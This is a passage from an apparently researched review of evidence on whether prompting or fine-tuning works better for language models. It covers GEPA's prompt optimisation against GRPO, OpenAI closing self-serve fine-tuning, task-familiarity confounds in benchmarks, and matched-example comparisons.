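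In each round, GEPA runs the current system on three training examples and records everything the system does. The scoring program adds written comments where it can, such as which articles the search failed to find. A language model then reads one of the prompts and these records, and writes a new version meant to prevent the failures. GEPA runs the new version on the same three examples, and if the score improves, it adds that version to a pool of candidates and tests it on the whole validation set.

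The choice of which candidate to revise next mattered a great deal. Always revising the one with the highest average can leave the search stuck on a single approach that can't be improved further. GEPA instead compares candidates on each validation example separately. It keeps any candidate that no other beats on at least one example, unless others match or beat it on every example. If prompt A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and prompt B only 45, but B gets five right that A misses, B stays in the pool because it may contain an idea that A lacks. GEPA picks from this pool at random, giving better odds to candidates that lead on more examples, and at the end returns the one with the best average.

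Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Always revising the best candidate raised the average score by 6.1 points over the starting prompts, while GEPA's rule raised it by 12.4. Someone who tried only the simpler search would have underestimated the gain from better prompts by about half.

The finished prompts give specific, practical advice. GEPA's prompt for the second HotpotQA search on GPT-4.1 Mini explains that the first search usually covers only one of the things in the question, and warns against paraphrasing the question again. It gives the example that if the summary has the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region.

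### GEPA against reinforcement learning

To compare GEPA with fine-tuning, Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with others at the same question. They used LoRA and 24,000 rollouts for each task. GEPA started from the same systems but changed only their prompts. Qwen3 8B wrote the new prompts itself, so no stronger model supplied any knowledge.

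| Task | What the system has to do | Test size | Starting prompts | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that need several articles | 300 | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | Find all the articles needed to check a claim | 300 | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | Use an outside model without revealing private details | 221 | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
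| IFBench | Obey precise rules about the form of an answer | 294 | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | Solve maths problems | about 123 | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 | Solve problems from a maths competition | 30, five times each | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| Average | | | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

Fine-tuning scored 3.7 points higher than the starting prompts but 5.9 points lower than the best prompts that GEPA found. Whether fine-tuning comes out ahead therefore depends on the prompt it is compared with, as critics of the reported gaps maintain. It also depends on the optimiser used to find that prompt. MIPROv2, an earlier program that searches for instructions and solved examples together, averaged 47.84, about a point below fine-tuning.

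GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts on average. The paper's figure of up to 35 times fewer comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 rollouts but continued searching for almost 3,000 more.

Two of the six tasks, HotpotQA and HoVer, account for 93% of GEPA's average lead over GRPO, and they use nearly the same search system. GEPA leads by 19 points on HotpotQA and 14 on HoVer, far more than chance would explain, since the standard error of each difference is about 4 points. On the other four tasks, the averages are nearly equal, at 52.95 for GRPO and 53.60 for GEPA. GEPA's lead on LiveBench-Math is equivalent to less than one question.

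Fine-tuning won on AIME-2025, by 38% to 32%. The test has only 30 problems. Each was answered five times, and the trained model got nine more of the 150 answers right. Even if those answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 5.5 points. So the result is weak evidence that training is better for competition maths, and equally weak evidence that prompting can match it. MIPROv2's prompts scored 20% on AIME, lower than the starting prompt.

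Other studies may have found little benefit from prompt optimisers because of the kind of task they tested. Aali and colleagues gained almost nothing from one once the model was writing out its reasoning, and most of their benchmarks consisted of questions posed one at a time. GEPA gained 3 and 5 points on the two maths tests, where the system also makes a single call with chain of thought. Its large gains came from systems with several steps, whose one-line prompts contained little about the purpose of each step. An engineer with some experience of search could probably have achieved part of those gains by rewriting the prompts by hand.

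### Was the training any good?

A weak training run makes prompting look better than it is, just as lazy prompts do for fine-tuning. The run here shows signs of being weak. After 24,000 rollouts, the trained model answered three more of the 300 HotpotQA questions correctly than it had before, and it scored a point below the untrained baseline on IFBench. The IFBench result is weaker evidence, because the test uses 58 kinds of rule that do not appear in the training data, and MIPROv2's prompts also scored below the baseline. A variant of GEPA that merges parts of different candidates did much worse, at 28.23. The small gain on HotpotQA is harder to explain without a weak run, because its training and test questions are of the same kind.

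Agrawal and colleagues say that recent work with GRPO typically uses up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so 24,000 is a modest budget. Their settings list 500 training steps, with gradients accumulated over 20 steps before each update. Read literally, that means the weights changed only 25 times. They did try several learning rates and other settings by hand, and they checked the model on validation questions every 20 steps to stop at a good point.

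LoRA is unlikely to have held the training back, at least on the task Agrawal and colleagues used to test this, a shortened version of HoVer with a single prompt to optimise. In a further experiment, they used GRPO to train all of the model's weights, and GEPA kept a similar lead. But HoVer is one of the two tasks on which GEPA had already done best, and the experiment doesn't show whether a longer GRPO run would have caught up.

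GEPA also received more information than GRPO did. On the search tasks, its feedback named the articles the system should have found, whereas GRPO received only a score. The comparison is still fair for someone choosing between the two methods, because the information was available and GEPA could use it. It is less useful for separating the effect of changing the prompt from the effect of changing the weights. Supervised fine-tuning could have used the same information, for instance by training the model on queries that found the missing articles, but the experiment did not test this. It also did not test whether training on top of GEPA's prompts would raise scores further.

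The experiment shows that a thorough prompt search can beat a moderate amount of reinforcement learning on the same model, by a wide margin on multi-step search, but not that the best prompt equals the best training. It also leaves open whether such a prompt search would have raised scores on the legal tasks. The Lawma template was much fuller than GEPA's one-line starting prompts, so it had less room to improve, but Lawma did not use a program to rewrite the coding rules based on the model's mistakes.

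Prompts can also be reused with another model, whereas fine-tuned weights are useful only in the model that was tuned. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that Qwen3 8B had written for itself and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompts raised its average over the six tasks from 53.03 to 62.03, compared with 65.22 when GEPA worked on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. They must therefore contain information about the tasks, not just phrasing that suits one model.

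### OpenAI winds down fine-tuning

OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-4o in 2024 and called it "one of the most requested features from developers". On 7 May 2026, the company told developers it was closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's timeline, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access that day, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the base models, and it plans to retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January.

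The timeline gives no reason for the shutdown, but an email to developers did. According to *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), the email described newer models such as GPT-5.5 as "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models". It added that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so OpenAI is seeing fewer uses that require fine-tuning. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents and so benefits if developers move from changing model weights to building software around them.

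OpenAI can see how many customers fine-tune its models and how often they use the results, which outside researchers cannot, so its decision is good evidence that demand was too low to justify the platform. The stated reason is also plausible for tasks that need consistent formatting, which OpenAI's developer guide, *Model optimization*, lists among the benefits of fine-tuning. If a new model keeps to a format when prompted, customers no longer need to fine-tune for that purpose.

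The decision does not show that fine-tuning adds nothing to a well-prompted model. The email contains no scores, and "cheaper and faster" is about cost and speed. Customers were also choosing between different models. In August 2026 the guide listed GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini models as available for fine-tuning, but none from the GPT-5 family, so a customer had to choose between training an old model and prompting a much better new one. Demand would have fallen even if fine-tuning still improved any given model as much as before. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page recommends the same kind of switch, from fine-tuned GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 without fine-tuning.

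Observers disagree about the meaning of OpenAI's decision to withdraw access to its models' weights. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) sets out two readings. In the first, the largest models keep improving at so many things that adjusting their weights matters less. In the second, the big laboratories are training their models ever more closely for a few uses and for their own software, which makes the models harder to adapt to anyone else's uses or software. The second reading would make the access OpenAI withdrew more valuable to outsiders.

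Other companies have not done the same. As Sawers reported in May 2026, customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services, and anyone can train an open model. He quotes the consultant Rinat Abdullin, who thinks fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money compared with the alternatives. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI systems, says most engineers have stopped training models. But according to Voss, a few firms with their own machine learning teams, such as the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, are training more than ever, using reinforcement learning on their own products. If Voss is right, the firms best able to measure the gains from training still find it worth the money.

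## The case that the gap measures unfamiliarity with the task

A third view is that fine-tuning helps a model less the more it has already trained on similar tasks. A model whose original training included many multiple-choice questions would gain little from more of them, while an equally capable model trained mostly on ordinary web pages could gain a great deal. The fine-tuning gap would then depend on past training as much as on ability.

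Differences in familiarity could explain why fine-tuning has won in some studies and prompting in others. Lawma's large gain came on legal tasks that were nearly all new to machine learning research, while prompting beat fine-tuned systems on school maths and medical exam questions, which are more likely to have appeared in models' training data. But this explanation was formed after the results were known, and testing it requires experiments that deliberately vary how familiar a task is.

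The main evidence comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt's *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). They use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge of a test to shape a model's training, without training on the test questions themselves. For instance, Qwen's developers included instructions and answers in the pretraining data, and StableLM 2's developers reworked some of their text to look more like question answering. Gemma's and Llama 3's developers chose the mix of training text partly by checking how it affected benchmark scores. The researchers consider these practices legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but the practices make scores hard to compare.

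### Older and newer models at equal compute

The study tested 56 base models, which have had only their original training. They range from 70 million to 70 billion weights, and the newest models date from June 2024. The two tests were MMLU, a set of four-option questions on general knowledge, and GSM8K, the school maths problems described earlier. Every prompt contained five solved examples in the standard format of a public leaderboard.

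Newer models often train on much more text, so the comparison has to allow for computing power. The team estimated this as 6 × weights × training tokens. By that formula Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used nearly as much compute as Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is compute and *r* is the score from guessing. Models score about *r* until log *C* reaches the threshold *c*, after which accuracy rises by *α* for each unit of log *C*. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. *ε* is the variation in scores that the equation doesn't explain, which was less than 10% of the total. The team chose November 2023 because developers' technical reports began to mention training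 on the test task around then. Moving the date two months either way made little difference.

At equal compute, the newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. This reduced the difference to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models were now very slightly ahead on MMLU.

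The older models had caught up because they gained far more from the training. Some that had been guessing gained more than ten points, while newer models improved comparatively little. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate this difference directly in an appendix, using a more flexible curve for compute. Fine-tuning added 7.1 points more for older models than for newer ones on MMLU (standard error 1.8) and 16.8 points more on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). Models that used the same amount of compute can therefore differ widely in how much fine-tuning raises their scores above those from a standard few-shot prompt.

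The Pythia models show that prompted scores can mislead. With the standard prompts, every Pythia model in the study did no better than chance, so larger versions seemed no better than smaller ones. After fine-tuning, their scores rose with compute in much the same way as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

The training settings may have suited the older models better. The Qwen 2 models and four other newer ones got worse when trained at the usual learning rate, which controls the size of each update, so the team used a lower rate for them. On MMLU, the team also gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and left the older models at their original settings. This moved the newer models' estimated lead only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

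### Recreating the lead and making it appear

If newer models lead because of what they trained on, giving older models similar training should produce the same lead. The team took the older models above a minimum level of compute, fine-tuned a copy of each for one pass through the task data, and compared the copies with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When the team then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

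Training on maths problems should raise maths scores, so the important findings are that the lead was about the right size and that further training for both groups removed it. In a related test, a program was used to distinguish newer models from older ones based only on their compute and score, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On GSM8K, it was right 74% of the time when the older models had no extra training, but only 53% after those models had trained on 64,000 examples.

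The second check changed the form of the question. ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both have four possible answers per question. In their usual "cloze" form, the prompt leaves out the answers, and a program picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. MMLU prompts instead list the answers, and the model chooses a letter.

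With cloze scoring, older and newer models differed by only 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When the team rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Fine-tuning all the models on the multiple-choice data reduced the differences to 1.4 and 0.9. Conversely, switching MMLU to cloze scoring cut the newer models' lead from about 7 points to less than 1.

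Memorised test questions can't easily explain this pattern, because a model that had memorised the answers should do well with either question format. The newer models seem to have become better at answering multiple-choice questions, without necessarily knowing more. This also matters for prompting, because changing the format made the lead on ARC and HellaSwag appear or disappear with no change to the weights. Part of what older models gain from fine-tuning on MMLU may be skill at choosing a letter, which they wouldn't need if the questions were asked another way. There is no equivalent check for GSM8K, where training on 600,000 maths problems may well have taught the older models some mathematics.

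### Fine-tuning every model before ranking it

If models have had different amounts of practice at a task, one remedy is to give them all the same practice before testing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark at three learning rates and kept the version that did best on validation questions.

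The study used Kendall's τ to measure how closely two benchmarks agree on the ranking of the models. This is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ across pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 with zero-shot prompts to 0.76 after fine-tuning. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed, on average, on the better of two models about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

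We would expect such agreement if uneven practice had distorted the prompted scores, but fine-tuning might instead have created the shared ranking. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the text of articles and papers from 2025, which were too recent for any of the models to have seen. When base models were ranked by this measure before any fine-tuning, the ranking agreed with those after fine-tuning with an average τ of 0.78. Fine-tuning therefore appears to reveal differences that already existed between base models. For models trained to follow instructions, the average τ was only 0.51.

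These rankings are weaker evidence about best-effort prompting, because some models may have ranked low due to problems that a few solved examples would have fixed, such as giving answers in the wrong form. The choice of benchmarks also somewhat favours fine-tuning, because the team excluded six for anomalies in training, including cases where more than a fifth of the models failed to improve.

### Practice with one labelled example

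Supervised fine-tuning supplies thousands of correct answers, so it can teach the model new skills as well as give it practice. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) uses a training method that supplies almost none. The model first trains on a single labelled example with reinforcement learning, which mainly teaches it the form of the task. It then answers each test question 32 times and is rewarded for answers that match the most common one, whether or not that answer is correct.

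Training on the test questions, even without their answers, could fit the model to those particular questions. To check, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a 500-question maths test and compared their scores on the two halves. The scores were almost the same.

The researchers applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to several versions that others had fine-tuned to reason better. In the published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by 27 points on average. After all the models received the new training, that lead almost disappeared. Results for a small Llama model were similar. Its base version rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on the 500-question test, and a fine-tuned version's lead shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8.

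The base models had only one correct answer to learn from, so they can't have learned much new mathematics. Most of the ability must have been there already, which strongly supports the familiarity view. The size of the change is less certain, because the earlier scores for the fine-tuned models came from their original papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later ones with a limit of 3,072 tokens per answer. The fine-tuned Llama model's score fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, which may reflect the different test conditions. Rewarding the most common answer also trains a model to give in one attempt what a vote over many attempts would have given. Voting needs no training, so best-effort prompting could probably have achieved some of the same gain.

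The method also helped on a less familiar task, diagnosing patients from their history, examination, laboratory results and scans. The small model Gemma 3 1B rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, and MedGemma 4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%. But practice without answers can fail badly. When Wang and Heckel skipped the labelled example, a small Qwen model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because giving the same answer every time guarantees that the responses agree.

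Some of their results count against a pure familiarity view. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had trained on the output of a much stronger model, kept its lead over the base model, so that training had apparently added real ability. In supervised fine-tuning, the same small model's scores also differed by more than 16 points depending on which of four sets of 1,000 reasoning examples it trained on. If scores depend this much on the data, fine-tuning doesn't simply reveal a fixed level of ability that prompting failed to show.

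### Two models on Chinese court cases

A more recent comparison seems to fit the pattern of large gains for older models and small ones for newer models. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Qwen3 8B on 2.73 million examples from Chinese court documents, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They used supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In the test, a model writes a court's reasoning and ruling from the facts of a case and receives a score from 0 to 1.

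| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Gain | Qwen3 8B, before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.337 | 0.645 | 0.308 | 0.641 | 0.779 | 0.138 |
| Criminal charge | 0.221 | 0.893 | 0.672 | 0.960 | 0.974 | 0.014 |
| Payments ordered in civil cases | 0.117 | 0.671 | 0.554 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.016 |
| Laws cited | 0.099 | 0.437 | 0.338 | 0.315 | 0.689 | 0.374 |

On average, Llama gained more than twice as much as Qwen, but the shares of errors that fine-tuning removed were much closer, at 46% for Llama and 38% for Qwen. Qwen could already name the charge almost perfectly, so it had little left to gain there, but it gained more than Llama at citing the right laws, where both models started low.

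The age of the models is also a doubtful explanation. Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, has probably trained on far more Chinese text than Meta's Llama, so language could account for much of the difference. The same paper includes questions on the ethics rules for New York judges, with separate training data on American law. On those questions, Llama rose from 49.3% to 62.3% and Qwen from 59.6% to 68.8%, so their errors fell by similar shares, 26% and 23%. Familiarity with Chinese or with Chinese law would explain this pattern better than a general difference between older and newer models.

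The baseline scores probably come from an untuned few-shot prompt. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026), who introduced the Chinese test in *ChJGBench*, gave every model the same few-shot template and examples, and described no search for better ones. Hu and colleagues appear to have used the same set-up, since their scores for DeepSeek-R1 on charges, fines and prison terms match those in *ChJGBench* to within 0.001. The gains of 0.308 and 0.138 would then be gains over that untuned prompt, and they include whatever the models learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

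### Ceilings, harder tests and better prompts

A newer model's small gain could also reflect a ceiling on scores instead of familiarity with the task, but a ceiling can't fully explain the results on MMLU and GSM8K. If an older model scores 40%, a newer one scores 59%, and fine-tuning takes both to 70%, it removes half of the older model's errors but only 27% of the newer one's. Whenever two models finish level, the one that started lower has gained more, both in points and in the share of errors removed.

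Ceilings are a more serious problem with stronger models. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) gives GSM8K scores for large base models, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. Kimi-K2 reached 97.9% before any instruction tuning, so further training could have added at most 2.1 points. We can learn almost nothing about what a model trained on from a small gap in such a case. A test can also have a practical ceiling well below 100%. On payments in the Chinese cases, the best model tested scored 0.758, not far above the 0.708 that Qwen3 8B reached with prompting alone.

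The older models did not catch up on every benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their comparison on five harder benchmarks, using the models they had already fine-tuned. The newer models' lead fell from 1.4 points to 0.2 on GPQA, a set of science questions, and from 1.5 to zero on MuSR, a reasoning test. But it fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Both remaining leads were statistically significant.

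They suggest that the practice data did not match these tests closely enough, since MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. That supports their explanation, but the newer models might also be somewhat better at hard problems. Even on GSM8K, the appendix's estimate of the remaining lead has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the tests could have missed a real advantage of up to about 6 points.

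Better original training can leave a lasting advantage. *DAiSy* (2026) describes a way of selecting more useful text for a model's original training. A model with 720 million weights trained this way kept a lead of 2.0 to 4.8% in average accuracy after instruction tuning. Because instruction tuning trains a model to follow instructions in general rather than to do the test task, this result is only indirect evidence against the familiarity view.

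Researchers usually can't see what a model trained on, so Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors infer its familiarity with a task from how it responds to fine-tuning. If a small gain counts as proof that the task was familiar and a large one as proof that it was new, no result could contradict the view that the gap measures unfamiliarity. Their experiments avoid this problem by changing the amount of practice or the form of the question. A single gap for a single model, as in Lawma, usually comes with no such check.

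The comparison of older and newer models shows that familiarity with the task affects how much fine-tuning raises scores above those from a standard few-shot prompt. It is weak evidence about best-effort prompting because the prompts contained far fewer examples than the training data, as in Lawma's few-shot test.

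## Whether the gap survives when prompts get the same examples

Most of the comparisons so far, including those with GPT-3 and Lawma, gave fine-tuning far more labelled examples than the prompt. Researchers have to give both methods the same examples to separate the effect of changing the weights from the effect of seeing more examples.

### Sixteen examples for each method

Before 2023, several studies had concluded that prompted models handle questions unlike the examples better than fine-tuned models do. Fine-tuned models seemed to learn shortcuts that worked only on data resembling their training set. But one of these studies compared GPT-3 with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, and GPT-3 has about 500 times as many weights.

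In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared fine-tuning and prompting on models of the same size. They gave each of seven of Meta's open OPT models, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion weights, 16 examples, either in the prompt or as training data. They repeated this with ten random sets of examples. The main tasks were RTE and a version of MNLI without the neutral cases, so in both the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

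The in-domain test used new questions from the same dataset. The out-of-domain test, HANS, uses pairs of sentences that share their words, but the first sentence implies the second in only some of the pairs. "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", and a model that only checks for shared words will get such pairs wrong. The table shows the fine-tuned score minus the prompted score, in points, for models of equal size. The two pairs of HANS columns differ in how the researchers chose a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training.

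| Weights | RTE | MNLI | HANS after RTE, checkpoint chosen in-domain | HANS after MNLI, checkpoint chosen in-domain | HANS after RTE, checkpoint chosen on HANS | HANS after MNLI, checkpoint chosen on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 350 million | 5 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.3 billion | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2.7 billion | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 6.7 billion | 1 | −1 | 12 | 9 | 15 | 12 |
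| 13 billion | 0 | −3 | 11 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 30 billion | 1 | −6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

On in-domain tests, fine-tuning beat prompting by 3 to 8 points on the four smallest models. On the three largest, it matched prompting on RTE and was slightly behind on MNLI. According to the paper's conclusion, fine-tuning is ahead both in-domain and out-of-domain at 30 billion parameters, but the appendix, where these figures come from, shows prompting 6 points ahead on MNLI.

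The out-of-domain results contradicted the earlier belief. At equal size, fine-tuned models did about as well as prompted ones on HANS or better, and much better at 6.7 and 13 billion weights. Results on RTE with a second family of models, Pythia, were similar. At 30 billion weights, however, fine-tuning led on HANS when Mosbach and colleagues used HANS itself to choose the checkpoint, but not when they used in-domain questions.

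Sixteen examples is a small amount of data for either method. OPT's context window holds only 2,048 tokens, too few for 32 RTE examples. Fine-tuning has no such limit, and its scores kept rising up to 128 examples. The prompts were also plain, with no chain of thought.

An earlier comparison that favoured fine-tuning gave both methods the same number of examples but used different models. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) introduced T-Few, which trains a small set of parameters added to T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. With 20 to 70 examples per task, T-Few reached a median of 72.4% over nine datasets, while few-shot GPT-3, about 16 times larger, scored 66.6%. But T0 had already been trained on many other language tasks and scored 66.9% with no examples, so it matched GPT-3 even before T-Few was applied.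 T-Few raised T0's score by 5.5 points over zero-shot prompting, which worked better for T0 than few-shot prompting did.

### Hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt

By 2024, some models could take prompts of tens of thousands of tokens or more, long enough to hold a whole training set. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 did better on both classification and writing tasks with many-shot prompts than with few-shot ones. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) compared many-shot prompting with fine-tuning.

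The experiments used five datasets in which a model sorts short questions or requests into categories, such as "lost or stolen card". The number of categories ranges from 6 to 151. Most of the prompting experiments used versions of Llama 2 7B that other developers had adapted to read longer texts. Increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 1,000 raised one version's accuracy by 36.8 points on average. A researcher who put only 10 examples in the prompt would have attributed most of that gain to fine-tuning.

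When examples were few, prompting generally beat LoRA. On most datasets LoRA never caught up, even with more examples than the prompts could hold. Training all the weights did better and, on most datasets, scored highest of any method once it had far more examples than would fit in a prompt. Fine-tuning therefore overtakes prompting, if at all, at several thousand examples. On the dataset with 151 categories, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples.

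Bertsch and colleagues gave fine-tuning an unfair advantage by choosing each checkpoint on the test questions, so checkpoint selection does not explain prompting's lead when there are few examples. But they also put fine-tuning at a disadvantage by tuning its settings on only one of the five datasets and by replacing the model's usual output with a new layer that has one output per category. That layer needs more training data when there are more categories, whereas a prompted model can read the category names. Each test had only 250 questions, so a score of 88% has a standard error of about 2 points.

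To learn why long prompts help, the team limited which examples the model could connect with one another, but let the test question draw on all of them. When the model processed the examples in blocks of about 50, with almost no links between distant blocks, it kept 95% of its accuracy on a set of banking queries. This suggests that the model mainly looks up the examples most like the question, rather than combining all of them into a general rule. If so, many-shot prompting should work best when a new question closely resembles one of the examples.

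### Repeats in 2025 and 2026

Later papers differ on how many examples fine-tuning needs to overtake prompting. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that methods involving fine-tuning often beat prompting alone with as few as 10 to 100 examples. It chose the training settings using only the data each method was allowed, so extra labels can't explain the result. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in a prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000. The fine-tuned model kept improving with more data, while prompted scores fell sharply beyond about 900 examples.

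Such declines are evidence against the idea that prompts need only more examples. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 76% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, with 256 examples and 73% with 512. That 3-point drop could be chance on a test of a few hundred questions, but the decline beyond 900 examples was much steeper. Bertsch and colleagues, however, saw scores rise or level off on nearly every dataset. The best number of examples has to be found separately for each model and task, and using as many examples as fit may understate what prompting can do.

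These experiments mostly used small models or models from 2024. When researchers test a current frontier model, they usually prompt it and fine-tune a different model. *OraclePhys* (2026) trained a model on 4,000 solved problems in structural mechanics and compared it with a frontier model given none of them. Adding 32 worked examples to the frontier model's prompt narrowed the gap without closing it. The remaining gap still combines the effects of the 4,000 examples, the training and the choice of model.

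### Languages that no model has seen

Even a comparison with matched examples can mislead if the gap depends on familiarity, because one model may already have been trained on the task. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by testing models on invented languages. In one language, whose words are digits, a rule might allow a block to be either 9 8 7 or 8 7, and further rules set the order in which blocks combine into longer strings. The strings have no meaning and the model gets no instructions, so it has to infer the pattern from up to 1,024 valid strings, provided either during fine-tuning or in the prompt.

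The test measures AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen valid string than to a randomly chosen string made invalid by one edit. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. AUC compares probabilities only within the same model, because raw probabilities can differ between a fine-tuned and a prompted model for reasons unrelated to how well either has learned the language.

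Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. Prompted scores varied much more. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the Qwen and Mistral families averaged 0.78 and the Llama 3 family 0.59. On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning beat prompting for most models, and the gap grew with the number of examples. Prompting nearly matched fine-tuning on Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B.

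Most of the many-shot results above also used Llama 2 7B, which may be one reason prompting did so well there. Another may be that category names such as "lost or stolen card" contain meaningful words that a prompted model can use, unlike strings of digits from an invented grammar. On this evidence, fine-tuning can beat prompting by a real margin when both get the same examples and the pattern is new to the model.

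The results on invented languages also give some support to the familiarity view. When the team kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that were rare in the models' original training data, prompted scores fell to their lowest while fine-tuned scores changed much less, so the gap widened.

Fine-tuning's lead disappeared when the team changed the rules of the language after the model had learned it. Fine-tuned and prompted models then did equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original. On MNLI, however, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better out-of-domain, as in the OPT experiments. They suspect that some models had already been trained on the MNLI data.

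### Facts and their consequences

These tests all measure whether a model can apply a pattern to new cases. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested another kind of generalisation, drawing conclusions from facts. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash sets of invented facts either as training data or in the prompt.

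One dataset described two groups of fictional celebrities. In the first group, the name always came before the description, while in the second, the order varied between examples. The test gave descriptions from the first group and asked for the names. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, because it chose other names it had learned to produce after a description. Training on "A is B" makes B more likely to follow A but does little to make A more likely to follow B. When "A is B" is in the prompt, the model can use it in either direction.

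Prompting also did better at inferring a third fact from two others, such as "all troff are yomp" from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon". Its lead was smaller on a larger set of facts about 110 invented categories. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, because longer prompts confused the model. Many facts appeared in several documents, but if anything, leaving out the other documents handicapped prompting.

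Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training facts and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning, which had been behind, then matched prompting and in many cases beat it. The original facts already contained this information, but the extra text made it available to training. On a smaller version of Gemini, fine-tuning without the extra text beat prompting on some of the questions, including those that combine two facts.

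Their experiment with an invented mathematical procedure fits the other results better. The model had to transform expressions using rules it could infer only from examples. Prompting was usually better with few examples but hardly improved with more, whereas fine-tuning improved steadily. Prompting is therefore the better choice for reasoning about a body of facts, at least compared with simple fine-tuning, but fine-tuning is better when the model must learn a procedure and many worked examples are available.

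### How far a prompted score can move

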